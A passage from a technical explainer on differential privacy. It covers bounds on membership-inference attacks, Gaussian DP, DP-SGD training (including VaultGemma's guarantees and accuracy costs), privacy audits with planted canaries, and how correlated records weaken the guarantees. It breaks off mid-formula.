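Both older limits follow from TPR ≤ e^ε × FPR alone. Subtracting the FPR from each side gives an advantage of at most (e^ε − 1) × FPR, which is at most e^ε − 1 because the FPR cannot exceed 1. Erlingsson and colleagues rearranged the inequality to get an advantage of at most (1 − e^−ε) × TPR, and then set the TPR to 1. At ε = 1, reaching their limit would take an attacker who always detects Ann when she is in the data and wrongly says she is there 37% of the time when she is not. The other inequality rules this out, because an attacker who never misses her must always say she is in the data, even when she is not. The best an attacker can do at ε =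 1 is a true positive rate of 73% with a false positive rate of 27%.

If a coin toss decides whether Ann's record goes in, the probability of guessing correctly is (1 + advantage)/2, and this probability is at most 1/(1 + e^−ε). *Why Does Differential Privacy with Large Epsilon Defend Against Practical Membership Inference* (2024) states the limit in this form. The limit equals the highest probability that an undecided neighbour can reach, so its value at ε = 1, 73%, also appeared in the Bayesian table.

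No tighter limit follows from ε alone, because some mechanisms reach this one. Suppose the clinic published only a yes or no to the question "Is Ann a patient?", and told the truth with probability 3/4. Then e^ε is 3 and the limit is (3 − 1)/(3 + 1) = 0.5. A neighbour who believes the answer has an advantage of 0.75 − 0.25 = 0.5, which equals the limit. The Laplace mechanism falls slightly short of it. At ε = 0.5, the neighbour's guess from one noisy count is right 61% of the time, and the limit is 62%.

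### Attackers who avoid false alarms

The advantage gives equal weight to missed members and false accusations. *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* (Carlini, Chien and colleagues, 2021) shows what this can hide by comparing two imaginary attacks. Attack A identifies a known 0.1% of users perfectly and guesses at random for everyone else. Attack B is right 50.05% of the time for each user. Both have the same average accuracy, but attack A is a serious breach and attack B is useless.

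They found the same problem in a real attack, the loss-threshold attack of Yeom and colleagues, which was right 60% of the time against an image classifier. Among the 1% of images with the lowest loss, where the attack was most confident of membership, it was right only 48% of the time. It was good at recognising non-members but could not reliably identify any members. Rezaei and Liu (2020), in *On the Difficulty of Membership Inference Attacks*, had complained that studies often left out the false alarm rate, and found that the best attacks of the time could not combine high accuracy with few false alarms.

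Carlini and colleagues therefore judge attacks by the true positive rate at a low false positive rate, and the two inequalities limit this too. When δ is zero, the true positive rate can't exceed the smaller of e^ε × FPR and 1 − e^−ε × (1 − FPR). At a false positive rate of 1%, this allows a true positive rate of at most

- 1.1% at ε = 0.1
- 2.7% at ε = 1
- 7.4% at ε = 2
- 99.97% at ε = 8.

At ε = 1, an attacker who keeps false positives to 1% detects Ann's data, when it was used, less than 3% of the time, compared with 1% for random guessing. A δ of one in a million would add almost nothing to these figures.

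This limit rules out attacks that the limit on the advantage allows. The strict loss threshold in the first section caught 20% of members at a false positive rate of 1%. Its advantage of 0.19 is well under the 0.46 that ε = 1 allows, but its true positive rate is over seven times the maximum for that false positive rate. An attack with those rates is possible only if ε is at least the natural logarithm of 20, about 3.

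An attacker can reach the limit with the clinic's noisy count. At ε = 0.5, the neighbour can keep the chance of wrongly accusing Ann to 1% by accusing her only if the published count is above 106.8. If she is a patient, the count exceeds 106.8 with a probability of 1.65%, which is exactly e^0.5 times the probability if she is not.

By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, the test that catches the most members at any chosen false positive rate guesses "member" when the ratio of the output's likelihoods under the two hypotheses is above a threshold. Differential privacy limits this ratio. Carlini and colleagues designed LiRA to approximate the test for trained models, where nobody can calculate the ratio exactly.

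### Gaussian differential privacy

Normal noise always needs a δ above zero, and infinitely many pairs of ε and δ are valid for the same noise. In *Gaussian Differential Privacy*, Dong, Roth and Su (2019) proposed instead describing the attacker's whole trade-off between false positives and false negatives.

Take two normal curves, both with a standard deviation of 1, one centred on 0 and the other on μ. Somebody draws one number from one of the curves, and the attacker has to say which curve it came from. A mechanism satisfies μ-Gaussian differential privacy (μ-GDP) if working out whether Ann's record is in the data is at least as hard as this, at every false positive rate. As a formula,

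TPR ≤ Φ(Φ⁻¹(FPR) + μ)

where Φ(x) is the probability that a number from the curve centred on 0 falls below x, and Φ⁻¹ goes the other way, from a probability to the corresponding x.

Suppose that μ = 1 and the attacker accepts a false positive rate of 1%.

1. The attacker guesses "member" when the number is above 2.33, because the curve centred on 0 produces such a number 1% of the time.
2. The curve centred on 1 is one unit closer to this threshold, so a number from it needs to be only 1.33 above its own centre.
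3. That happens 9.2% of the time, which is the highest possible true positive rate.

The advantage is greatest when the threshold is halfway between the two centres, and is then 0.38.

Normal noise with a standard deviation equal to the sensitivity divided by μ meets this definition exactly. A count has a sensitivity of 1, so μ = 1 means noise with a standard deviation of 1. Dong and colleagues consider a μ of 0.5 or less reasonably private and a μ of 1 borderline. At μ = 3 the attacker can limit both kinds of error to 7%, and at μ = 6 to about 0.1%.

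Under ε-DP, the original definition, an attacker's true positive rate is never more than e^ε times the false positive rate. Under GDP, the limit on this ratio rises as the attacker becomes more cautious and accepts a lower false positive rate. Kulynych and Honkela calculate that at μ = 1 the limit is 9 at a false positive rate of 1%, 18 at 0.1%, and 55 at 0.001%.

When two mechanisms add the same amount of noise, which one protects better depends on the false positive rate the attacker accepts. Terada, Ito and colleagues (2026) compared Laplace and normal noise with the same variance, for a quantity with a sensitivity of 1, in *Reporting Differential Privacy Guarantees via Operationally Equivalent ε*. At a false positive rate of 1%, the attacker could identify 2.7% of members under Laplace noise and 5.3% under normal noise. At a false positive rate of 50%, the figures were 82% and 76%, so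 normal noise protected better.

Under Gaussian differential privacy (GDP), an attacker who never makes a false accusation can never make a correct one either, because the bound on the true positive rate is 0 when the false positive rate is 0. A single pair of ε and δ doesn't guarantee this, since it allows a true positive rate of up to δ with no false positives.

Repeated releases are easier to handle with μ than with ε. The total μ is the square root of the sum of the squared μ values, so 100 releases at μ = 0.1 come to μ = 1, while 100 releases at ε = 0.1 come to ε = 10 under simple addition. Dong and colleagues also proved that when a mechanism combines many small private steps of almost any kind, the attacker's trade-off approaches the one for telling two normal curves apart. Kulynych and Honkela suggest dividing ε by 5 as a cautious conversion to μ, so an ε of 1 becomes a μ of 0.2.

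### Any method and any amount of computing

The two inequalities hold however the output is processed, so they hold whatever the attacker's computing power. Most encryption, by contrast, relies on certain calculations being too slow for an attacker, so a faster algorithm could break it. As *Bayesian and Frequentist Semantics for Common Variations of Differential Privacy* (2022) makes explicit, the inequalities do require that the attacker cannot predict the mechanism's random numbers, because an attacker who knew the noise could subtract it.

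A theorem that David Blackwell proved in 1953 gives another way to see this. Kairouz and colleagues use it to compare two mechanisms run on the same pair of neighbouring datasets. If every test on the first mechanism's output can be matched by a test on the second's, then someone who has only the second output can use it to generate a random output with exactly the same probabilities as the first. The yes-or-no answer about Ann, with a fixed chance of being false, allows every test that ε-DP allows. So any ε-DP output, even a model with billions of parameters, helps this attacker no more than one such answer. At ε = 1, the answer would be true 73% of the time.

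The inequalities also work in the other direction. Suppose that a mechanism with δ = 0 satisfies TPR ≤ e^ε × FPR for every pair of neighbouring datasets, whichever of the two counts as "member", and for every possible test. Take any set S of outputs, and consider the test that guesses "member" when the output is in S. Its TPR is Pr[M(D) ∈ S] and its FPR is Pr[M(D′) ∈ S], so the inequality becomes

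Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S]

which is the definition of ε-DP. A data holder who wants to limit every such test in this way therefore has no weaker option than differential privacy. Kairouz and colleagues proved the same equivalence for a positive δ.

Every part of the condition is necessary. A limit on the advantage alone would allow the lottery. A limit only on attackers who know less than all the other records is also too weak. *Why Does Differential Privacy with Large Epsilon Defend Against Practical Membership Inference* considers an attacker who knows a pool of records and that the data holder used a random half of them. The paper constructs a mechanism that keeps this attacker's accuracy to at most two-thirds but does not satisfy ε-DP for any finite ε. The mechanism is deterministic, so an attacker who knows all the other records can sometimes be certain about the last one.

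### What a large epsilon promises

An ε of 8 with δ = 0 rules out complete certainty but guarantees little else. It allows a mechanism that truthfully answers whether Ann was a patient 99.97% of the time, so knowing only that ε is 8 gives no mathematical reason to expect membership guesses to fail. Some protection remains against attackers who start with almost no suspicion. If Ann's chance of being a patient was one in a million, it can rise to only about 0.3%.

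A large ε does not show that an attack will succeed, however, because ε is an upper limit and the true leak may be much smaller. Different calculations can also give very different values of ε for the same algorithm. For a model trained with a fixed amount of noise, Erlingsson and colleagues got 51 by adding up the ε of every training step, 4.2 from a more careful theorem, and 0.5 from a newer method. The noise and the attacker's chances were the same in all three cases. Attacks on trained models often do much worse than the limit allows, although this may only mean that the attacks were weak.

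Reporting a guarantee as a single ε and δ also loses information. Gomez, Kulynych and colleagues (2025), in *Gaussian DP for Reporting Differential Privacy Guarantees in Machine Learning*, examined the settings of an image classifier whose developers had reported ε = 8 and δ = 0.00001. Under that guarantee alone, an attacker with a false positive rate of 10% could catch over 99.9% of members. A full analysis of the noise showed that the true limit was 61%, and that training satisfied GDP with μ = 1.57.

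The best-known large ε is the 19.61 that the US Census Bureau announced for the 2020 population counts used to draw voting districts. The Bureau protected these counts with normally distributed noise, rounded to whole numbers, and tracked the total privacy loss in a variant of differential privacy suited to such noise. It then converted the result into an ε with a δ of one in ten billion. According to Terada and colleagues, the 19.61 is the sum of two rounded figures, 17.14 for people and 2.47 for housing units. Adding the privacy losses for people and housing units before converting them to ε gives 17.44.

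Taken at face value, either figure puts almost no limit on guessing, since at a false positive rate of 1% it allows a true positive rate within a few hundred-millionths of 100%. Terada and colleagues went back to the original guarantee and found a limit of 70%, the same as for a mechanism with ε = 4.25 and no δ. Modelling the noise as normally distributed gave 49%, which agreed with simulations in *Bayesian and Frequentist Semantics for Common Variations of Differential Privacy*. An attacker who could detect a person's data half the time with so few false alarms would still be strong, but this calculation assumes the attacker knows every other record in the country.

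These figures cover only the noisy counts. The Bureau published some totals exactly, including the population of each state and the number of housing units in each census block. Its guarantee defines neighbouring datasets as two that differ by replacing one person's record with another, and Terada and colleagues' limits apply to the published data only when both datasets have the same values for these totals. Replacing a resident of Ohio with a resident of Texas would change both states' populations, so anyone could tell those two datasets apart with certainty.

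## Training a model with differential privacy

One patient can change the clinic's count by at most 1, so the clinic knows how much noise to add. Nobody has a useful limit of this kind on how much one record can change the parameters of a trained neural network. Training adjusts the parameters thousands of times, and each adjustment depends on the earlier ones, so a single record could in principle change the course of training. Noise large enough to cover the worst case would ruin the model. In *Deep Learning with Differential Privacy*, Abadi, McMahan and colleagues (2016) therefore limited each record's influence at every step of training and hid it with noise. Their algorithm, differentially private stochastic gradient descent (DP-SGD), is still the usual way to train a private model.

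### The algorithm

At each step of ordinary training, the algorithm takes a batch of examples and computes the gradient of the loss, a list with one number per parameter that gives the direction in which the loss rises fastest. It then moves the parameters slightly in the opposite direction. DP-SGD modifies this procedure.

1. Draw a batch at random. Each example enters with the same small probability, independently of the others.
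2. Compute a separate gradient for every example in the batch. Ordinary training needs only their average.
3. Clip each gradient. Its length, or norm, is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. If the length is more than a chosen limit C, shrink the whole gradient until its length is C. With C = 1, a gradient of (3, 4) has length 5 and becomes (0.6, 0.8).
4. Add up the clipped gradients, and add Gaussian noise with standard deviation σC to every entry of the sum. The number σ is the noise multiplier.
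5. Divide by the expected batch size and update the parameters.
6. Add the privacy cost of this step to a running total.

Clipping gives the sum a known sensitivity, because adding or removing Ann's example then moves it by at most C. Without clipping, one unusual record could produce an enormous gradient, just as one enormous bill could dominate the clinic's total. Developers often clip gradients in ordinary training too, to keep it stable, but they usually clip the batch's average gradient, which doesn't limit any one example's share of it.

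Gaussian noise obscures the effect that any one example still has on the sum of clipped gradients. An attacker who knows everything except whether Ann's example was in the batch learns the most by measuring the noisy sum along the direction of Ann's gradient, because the noise in other directions carries no information about her. Along that direction, her example shifts the sum by at most the clipping limit C, and the noise has a standard deviation of σC. The attacker must therefore distinguish two normal distributions whose means are at most μ = 1/σ standard deviations apart. This limit does not depend on the number of parameters in the model.

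The division and the update use only the noisy sum and the previous parameters, so they are post-processing and add no privacy loss. The running total in the last step, which Abadi and colleagues call the privacy accountant, relies on composition, which allows each step to depend on the earlier ones. The guarantee holds even if the attacker has the final parameters and every intermediate version, and controls the rest of the training data.

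### A worked example with full batches

Suppose that every step uses the whole dataset, that σ is 20, and that training takes 100 steps. Each step satisfies Gaussian differential privacy with μ = 1/20 = 0.05. Over 100 steps the total is

μ = √(100 × 0.05²) = 0.5

Under the formula for Gaussian differential privacy, an attacker who accepts a false positive rate of 1% detects Ann's data at most 3.4% of the time when it was used. The membership advantage is at most about 0.20 at any threshold.

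These limits are the same for 1,000 patients and for 100,000, but the model's quality depends on the number of patients. DP-SGD adds noise to the gradient for every parameter. With 10,000 parameters, the total noise has a length of about 20C × √10,000, or 2,000C. The clipped gradients of 1,000 patients add up to at most 1,000C, reached only if they all point the same way, so the noise would be at least twice as long as the signal. With 100,000 patients the sum could reach 100,000C, and the noise would be 2% of that. This is why DP-SGD needs a lot of data, and the problem gets worse as models grow.

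### Random batches

Using the full dataset at every step is too slow for most models, so developers with large datasets prefer to take many quick steps, each on a small part of the data. Choosing each part at random makes these steps much more private than they would otherwise be.

Abadi and colleagues describe a case in which each batch contains 1% of the data on average, σ is 4, and training takes 10,000 steps, so each example is used about 100 times. If the developer had instead divided the data into 100 fixed batches and gone through them in order, an attacker who knew the order could look only at the 100 steps that used Ann's example. Each of those steps has a μ of 0.25, and together they have a μ of √100 × 0.25 = 2.5. At a false positive rate of 1%, the attacker could detect Ann's example 57% of the time.

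With random batches, the attacker doesn't know which 100 steps include Ann's example, so they have to use all 10,000, along with the noise in them. Her example is in only 1% of the steps, so on average it shifts each step's sum by 1% of C. That shift is 0.01/4 = 0.0025 standard deviations of the noise, and over 10,000 steps it comes to √10,000 × 0.0025 = 0.25. For the same noise and the same amount of computing, the limit on the true positive rate at a false positive rate of 1% falls from 57% to 1.9%. The calculation is approximate, and it fails when σ is small, because a step that includes Ann's example then stands out from the rest.

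An exact calculation is difficult because the attacker sees a mixture of 2^T normal curves, one for each possible pattern of taking part over T steps, as Cherubin, Köpf and colleagues (2024) point out in *Closed-Form Bounds for DP-SGD against Record-level Inference*. They replace the mixture with a single normal curve, which gives a direct limit on the advantage in far less time than earlier methods. The error of this approximation shrinks as the noise grows. Abadi and colleagues instead tracked averages of powers of the likelihood ratio. For the case above, their method gave ε ≈ 1.26 with δ = 0.00001, while the best earlier theorem gave 9.34.

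The benefit depends on the batches being random. Abadi and colleagues noted that developers usually shuffle the data once and cut it into batches for efficiency, although the analysis assumes an independent draw for every example at every step. A guarantee calculated for independent draws doesn't automatically cover shuffled batches.

### Examples, sequences and people

DP-SGD hides one example, and the developer decides what counts as an example. In Abadi and colleagues' experiments, an example was one image and its label. The guarantee covers Ann if she contributed one image. If she contributed several, removing them all can change the sum by several times C, and μ grows in proportion. The full-batch case above would then give these limits.

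| Examples that Ann contributed | μ for all of them together | Highest true positive rate at a false positive rate of 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 3.4% |
| 4 | 2 | 37% |
| 10 | 5 | 99.6% |

A person who wrote hundreds of emails in a company's training data therefore gets almost no guarantee from example-level protection, even at a very small μ. An attacker may be unable to show that any particular email was in the data but still be able to show that the person's emails were.

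Language models raise a further difficulty because text has no natural unit for the guarantee to protect. Google's VaultGemma, a language model with 1 billion parameters, has a sequence-level guarantee. Its developers cut and packed the training text into sequences of 1,024 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word), and neighbouring datasets differ in one sequence. According to the model's technical report, *VaultGemma* (2025), a sequence may hold several short documents, and a long document may be split across several sequences.

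The guarantee is ε ≤ 2 with δ ≤ 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰, which limits an attacker with a false positive rate of 1% to a true positive rate of 7.4% on any one sequence. But the developers sampled some documents up to seven times, and each copy counts separately. For a document that fills one sequence and appears seven times, group privacy gives ε = 14 and a δ of about 0.00002, which allows an output to be over a million times as likely with the document as without it. For a phone number that appears on 50 web pages, the combined ε can be as high as 100. The report's introduction says that private training keeps the model from being "overly influenced by any single document or user's data", but a guarantee for sequences of 1,024 tokens is too weak to support that claim.

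User-level protection covers everything that one person contributed. The algorithm randomly samples people instead of examples, adds up each person's gradients, and clips the total to C. Ann's whole history can then change the sum by at most C, the same limit that example-level protection places on a single email. Google Research's *Fine-tuning LLMs with user-level differential privacy* describes this as strictly harder than protecting examples. It requires much more noise, and the problem gets worse as the model gets larger.

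If 1,000 people each contribute 100 emails and the algorithm clips each email's gradient to norm C, the gradients can add up to 100,000C. If it instead clips each person's combined gradient to C, they can add up to only 1,000C. The noise needed for the same μ doesn't change, so it is up to 100 times as large relative to the signal.

User-level protection is easiest to apply when the data are already sorted by person, as they are on phones. Google's Gboard keyboard trains its next-word prediction models by federated learning, in which each phone computes an update from its own text and sends only the update. The training algorithm can clip each phone's whole update and add noise to the total. According to Google Research's *Advances in private training for production on-device language models* (2024), the Spanish model became in 2022 the first neural network in production to be trained directly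 on user data with a formal guarantee (ε = 8.9, δ = 10⁻¹⁰). Even a user-level guarantee doesn't cover what other people typed about Ann.

### What privacy costs in accuracy

A model often has the most to learn from unusual examples, but clipping shrinks their gradients, and the noise makes every training step less precise. Developers have therefore mostly had to choose between a small ε and a good model.

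Training with differential privacy lowers the accuracy of image classifiers. *Revisiting the Provable-Auditable Privacy Gap of DP-SGD* (Modi, Balaji and colleagues, 2026) reviews results on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes. As of 2022, the best private training reached about 60% accuracy at ε ≈ 1 and needed an ε of about 8 to exceed 80%, while ordinary training reaches more than 99%. On ImageNet, a much larger set of photographs, *Setting ε is not the Issue in Differential Privacy* (2025) reports that the best fully private result is 39.2% at ε = 8, compared with about 90% without privacy.

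VaultGemma was the largest open language model trained from scratch with differential privacy when Google released it in 2025. Its report compares it with Gemma 3 1B, a Google model of the same size trained without differential privacy, and with OpenAI's GPT-2 from 2019. The scores below are percentages of questions answered correctly.

| Test | VaultGemma 1B | Gemma 3 1B | GPT-2 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
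| ARC-Easy (school science) | 51.8 | 71.3 | 51.1 |
| HellaSwag (choosing a sensible continuation) | 39.1 | 61.0 | 47.9 |
| Social IQa (everyday social situations) | 46.2 | 49.3 | not given |
| TriviaQA (general knowledge) | 11.2 | 39.8 | 6.0 |

The developers conclude that private training now gives a model about as useful as an ordinary one from roughly five years earlier. The largest gap is on TriviaQA, which tests recall of specific facts. The algorithm is designed to limit the influence of any fact that appears in only a few training sequences, whether it is a patient's diagnosis or the capital of a small country.

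The same weakness appears when the models write longer texts. *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* (2026) uses FactScore, the share of individual claims in a text that a reference source supports. On science topics, VaultGemma averaged 39.5%, Gemma 3 1B 50.4% and GPT-2 39.1%. On AI topics, they averaged 43.2%, 51.9% and 27.7%, respectively. Differential privacy does not explain all of the gap between VaultGemma and Gemma 3 1B, because VaultGemma used the older architecture, data and training recipe of Gemma 2.

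Private training also takes much more computing. VaultGemma's developers trained it for 100,000 steps on 2,048 of Google's TPU chips, with an average batch of 517,989 sequences and a noise multiplier of 0.61. After division by the batch size, the noise across all billion parameters has a length of about 0.04C, which is small beside an average gradient of up to C. With the same noise and a batch of 1,024, the length would be about 19C, and the model would learn nothing. The 13 trillion tokens of training data were enough for such large batches, so a given sequence entered about one batch in 25,000. The developers built their batches with a method close to the independent draws that the privacy analysis assumes, padding small batches and cutting down large ones. Google Research's *VaultGemma* reports that private training is also less stable, with sudden jumps in the loss.

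Most developers who want a private model fine-tune an existing one with DP-SGD rather than train one from scratch. *JAX-Privacy* (2026), which describes Google's software for private training, reports that the company has fine-tuned models with several billion parameters this way on thousands of machines. Fine-tuning gives better results than training from scratch because the model can already write, but *DP-SelFT* (2026) still describes the drop in performance compared with ordinary fine-tuning as often substantial. The privacy guarantee covers only the fine-tuning data. If the original model memorised Ann's address from the web, private fine-tuning doesn't remove it.

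### Why attacks fail at a large epsilon

Because of these drawbacks, many developers settle for an ε of about 8, which in theory allows an attacker to be right 99.97% of the time. In practice, attacks on such models mostly do poorly. *Why Does Differential Privacy with Large Epsilon Defend Against Practical Membership Inference* cites experiments by Carlini and colleagues in which training with ε of 8 or more was highly effective against the best attacks. This doesn't always hold. *Stolen Memories* (2019) tested a different attack on several datasets and warned that the benefits of a large ε "cannot be taken for granted".

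One explanation is that real attackers know less than the theory assumes, and that real data are easier to protect than the worst case. *Why Does Differential Privacy with Large Epsilon Defend Against Practical Membership Inference* separates these two effects. Its attacker knows a pool of records and that a random half of them went into the dataset. The paper defines a "practical" ε that limits this attacker's chance of a correct guess to at most 1/(1 + e^−ε), the same formula as before.

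In one simulation, a mechanism chose a central point for six records drawn from a pool of twelve. The ordinary ε was 28.5, which is too large to give a useful guarantee. The practical ε was 2.14, which limits an attacker to 89% accuracy in guessing whether a record was used. Most of the improvement came from the records being fairly alike, so none of them changed the result much.

In another simulation, two of the twelve records were extreme outliers, 100 times as large as they would otherwise have been. The ordinary ε was 10, but the practical ε was only about 0.12, which means the attacker could be right at most 53% of the time. An attacker who knows every record but one can see at once whether an outlier is missing, but an attacker who isn't sure about the other records can't tell which of them caused an odd result.

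A third simulation was closer to DP-SGD because it added Gaussian noise to an average of 100 records with 20 numbers each. An ordinary ε of 10 corresponded to a practical ε below 0.9, or about 71%, with a rather large δ of 0.01.

These results help explain the failure of real attacks, but they are a weak basis for choosing a large ε. The datasets were tiny and the statistics were simple, so the results give little direct evidence about neural networks. An attacker's uncertainty can also shrink as other organisations publish related data, so the practical ε doesn't compose as the ordinary ε does. The paper doesn't recommend the practical ε as a substitute for the ordinary one.

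Another possible explanation is that the accounting in DP-SGD assumes an attacker who sees every intermediate model, even though most developers release only the last one. Theorists have shown that hiding the intermediate models helps a great deal in some special cases. Cherubin and colleagues report that they tried and failed to find a better general limit for an attacker who sees only the final model.

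Two models with the same ε and δ can also differ in how much they leak. *Empirical Privacy Variance* (2025) fine-tuned the same language model on the same data many times, varying settings such as the batch size and the number of steps and adjusting the noise to keep the guarantee the same. Some of the resulting models revealed far more of the training text than others. The settings that gave the most useful models tended to leak more, so a developer who tunes for accuracy may increase leakage even though the reported ε stays the same.

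To test for memorised text, VaultGemma's developers took about a million samples of the training data, gave the model 50 tokens from each, and checked whether it continued with the next 50. They found no exact or approximate matches, while every non-private Gemma model produced some. This is good evidence that the model does not copy its training text, but weaker evidence that it hides which records were used in training, because an attacker can often detect a record that the model would never reproduce.

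### Audits with planted examples

To find out how much a training algorithm really leaks, an auditor can attack it under the best possible conditions. The auditor makes up an example that should be easy to detect, called a canary, such as a photograph with the wrong label. They train many models with the canary and many without it, and then try to tell the two groups apart, for instance from the loss on the canary. Rearranging the inequality for the true positive rate turns the result into a lower limit on ε:

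ε ≥ ln((TPR − δ) / FPR)

An attack with a true positive rate of 30% and a false positive rate of 1% shows that ε is at least 3.4, whatever value the developer has calculated. The true ε lies between this lower bound from the audit and the developer's calculated upper bound.

Audits of this kind need many models because the auditor has to estimate both rates from a sample. Even if the attack makes no mistakes on 1,000 models with the canary and 1,000 without it, the actual false positive rate could still be about 0.3%, so the audit can't prove an ε above roughly 5.8. Proving an ε of 8 directly would take about 9,000 models without the canary. Auditors can infer a larger ε from the same rates by assuming that the trade-off follows two normal curves. A true positive rate of 60% at a false positive rate of 10% proves only ε ≥ 1.8 by the formula above, but under this assumption it corresponds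 to μ ≈ 1.5, which means an ε of about 7 when δ is 0.00001.

The first audits of DP-SGD, by Jagielski and others, poisoned the training data. According to *Let's Ask Gauss* (2026), Nasr and others then carried out the first tight audit, using access to the inside of the training process. That access let them choose the canary's gradient directly, which few real attackers could do. Later auditors got close to the theoretical limit with weaker access, sometimes by planting an ordinary image and seeing only the final model. Modi and colleagues describe the results as discouraging for anyone who hoped the theory was too cautious, since the measured ε was within about 30% of the calculated one in several such settings. The calculated ε for DP-SGD is therefore close to the real privacy loss in the worst case, though typical records may be much safer.

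Training thousands of copies of a large language model is impractical, so auditors now often use a single training run. *Privacy Auditing with One (1) Training Run* (2023) introduced the method. The auditor prepares many canaries, tosses a coin for each to decide whether it goes into the data, and trains one model. The auditor then guesses "in" for the canaries with the most member-like scores, guesses "out" for those with the least, and skips the rest. If training satisfies ε-DP, each guess has at most the usual 1/(1 + e^−ε) chance of being correct.

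This limits how much an auditor can learn from a single run. If the auditor makes 100 guesses and all are right, they can conclude with 95% confidence that ε is at least about 3.5. If 60 are right, the lower limit is only 0.05. Weak canaries therefore give very low limits. *Optimizing Canaries for Privacy Auditing with Metagradient Descent* (2025) audited image classifiers trained from scratch with ε between 1 and 8. Randomly chosen canaries gave a lower limit of 0.15 at ε = 8 and 0.08 at ε = 1. Canaries optimised to be detectable gave limits several times higher for the same training algorithm.

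Language models are harder to audit in this way. *Natural Identifiers for Privacy and Data Audits in Large Language Models* (2026) uses random strings that already occur in training data, so the auditor doesn't have to plant any. For Pythia-1b, a billion-parameter model trained with ε = 5, the audit could prove only that ε was at least 0.09. The actual leakage could be almost zero or nearly 5.

Better canaries should narrow the gap. In *Advancing the State-of-the-Art in Empirical Privacy Auditing*, Mitchell, Andrew and colleagues (2026) had a language model write canaries at a high temperature, which makes its word choice more random. The resulting texts are strange enough to stand out but normal enough for a model to learn. The researchers added 3,000 of them to a collection of emails, fine-tuned a 12-billion-parameter model on it, and held out another 3,000 for comparison. They scored each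 canary by how much more probable fine-tuning had made it. These canaries were easier to detect than earlier types. Because they contain nobody's data, an auditor can also repeat them to measure how much protection a text loses when it appears several times. The researchers mostly audited models trained without privacy, so their results show how well the audit works but don't test DP-SGD's guarantee.

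A low audit result can also come from a defence aimed at the audit. Modi and colleagues added a filter to DP-SGD that removes suspicious examples during training, and proved that the filter leaves the calculated ε unchanged. The known audits with planted images then measured an ε of about 0, and the model lost little accuracy. Modi and colleagues acknowledge two possible explanations: the filtered algorithm may really leak less than the theory allows, or the existing audits may fail to detect what it leaks.

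Some measures don't use canaries. In *Epsilon*, Negoescu, Gonzalez and colleagues (2023) compare a finished model's losses on its training data with its losses on other data, and convert the true and false positive rates of an attack based on those losses into an ε for that model. They tested more than 500 models, and in every experiment on public data the result was below the ε used in training. Anyone with access to the model's predictions and both sets of data can calculate it, even for a model trained without differential privacy. But it measures how exposed the training records as a whole were to one simple attack, and the most vulnerable person may be far more exposed.

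### Audits that find faulty code

Audits are most decisive when the measured ε exceeds the promised one, because then something must be wrong. *Debugging Differential Privacy* (2022) audited the published code for a new training method that appeared to beat the previous best by a factor of 30. The audit showed, with 99.9999999% confidence, that the code did not meet its stated guarantee.

Implementation mistakes are easy to make because a program with too little noise still runs, and its model looks better than it should. *Privacy Audit as Bits Transmission* (2025) describes a program that divides each gradient by the batch size before clipping it, when it should clip first. Suppose the batch size is 500, the clipping limit is C, and a gradient has length 100C. The correct program clips the gradient to C and then divides, so it adds C/500 to the average. The faulty program divides first and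 gets C/5, which is under the limit, so it clips nothing. The example then has 100 times the influence that the noise was designed to hide. *Tight Auditing of Differentially Private Machine Learning* (2023) also reports audits that exposed clipping in the wrong order, and noise too small for a stated ε of 1.27.

According to *JAX-Privacy*, such errors persist because sampling, clipping, noise and accounting have to fit together exactly, while ordinary machine-learning software keeps these parts separate so that developers can swap them. An audit of the finished program can show that something is wrong but not where. *Privacy in Theory, Bugs in Practice* (2026) therefore proposes checking the program's internal steps as it runs, so that a developer can find the faulty one. An audit from outside also misses any error that doesn't push the measured ε above the promised one. If a developer promises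 an ε of 8 and the audit measures 3, the code may be correct, or its true ε may be 20 and the canaries too weak to show it.

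## Why the limit can fail when records are correlated

Suppose Bob lives with nine relatives, and a disease spreads so easily that either all ten of them have it or none do. A health agency publishes the number of infected people at each address, adding Laplace noise with ε = 0.5, which has a scale of 2. The published figure for Bob's address is 12, so the noise is 2 if all ten are ill and 12 if nobody is. The figure is therefore e^((12 − 2)/2) = e^5, or about 148, times as likely if everyone is ill. Someone who thought Bob had a 50% chance of being ill should now be 99.3% sure that he is, although ε = 0.5 seemed to limit that probability to 62%.

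Daniel Kifer and Ashwin Machanavajjhala published this example in 2011. The agency made no mistake, because one person's test result changes the count by at most 1, and the noise is large enough to hide that. But the ten results in this house always change together, so for any ε the factor is e^(10ε), the limit that group privacy sets for ten records.

Records are correlated when knowing one changes the probability that another has particular contents or is in the data at all. For example, the contents of relatives' diagnoses are correlated. The limit on membership inference can also fail when people's presence in the data is correlated.

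### Households that join a study together

Suppose researchers enrol either all ten members of a household or none of them, and publish a noisy count of the participants at each address with ε = 0.5. The published count for Bob's address is 12. Two people want to know whether Bob took part, and each initially thinks the chance is 50%.

A stranger who knows the enrolment rule but nothing else about the household can tell that the true count is either 10 or 0. A figure of 12 is 148 times as likely if the true count is 10 as if it is 0, so the stranger becomes 99.3% sure that Bob took part.

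A friend of the family knows that the nine relatives took part and that Bob was travelling when the researchers called. The friend thinks there is a 50% chance that they enrolled him later, which would make the true count 10 instead of 9. A published figure of 12 is only 1.65 times as likely if the true count is 10 as if it is 9, so the friend can be at most 62% sure that Bob took part.

The stranger learns more because the figure shows fairly clearly that people at this address took part, and the enrolment rule makes it likely that Bob was one of them. The friend already knew that the household took part, so the figure could only help them tell whether the count was 9 or 10, and the noise hides a difference of one person. If the rule had no exceptions, the friend would have been certain about Bob before the researchers published the figure and would have learned nothing from it.

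The limits on a membership guess assume a strong adversary, here the friend. If privacy means limiting how much an attacker learns, a mechanism that protects Bob from this well-informed attacker may not protect him as well from one who knows less. Either attacker may be the more dangerous one, depending on the data. *Differential Privacy as a Causal Property* (Tschantz, Sen and Datta, 2020) calls the name "strong adversary" misleading for this reason.

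If the stranger guesses that Bob took part whenever the figure is above 5, and that he didn't otherwise, the guess is right 96% of the time, with a membership advantage of 0.92. The limits for ε = 0.5 are 62% and 0.24.

### The step in the proof that needs independence

An attacker who doesn't know the other records has to average over all the datasets that Ann's record might have been part of. Humphries and colleagues show where this averaging requires independence. They use the replacement convention, so if Ann's record z is not in the data, somebody else's record z′ is there in its place. Let R be the rest of the records and t the published output. If Ann's record is in the data, the probability of t is

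Σ Pr[R | z] × Pr[M(R + z) = t]

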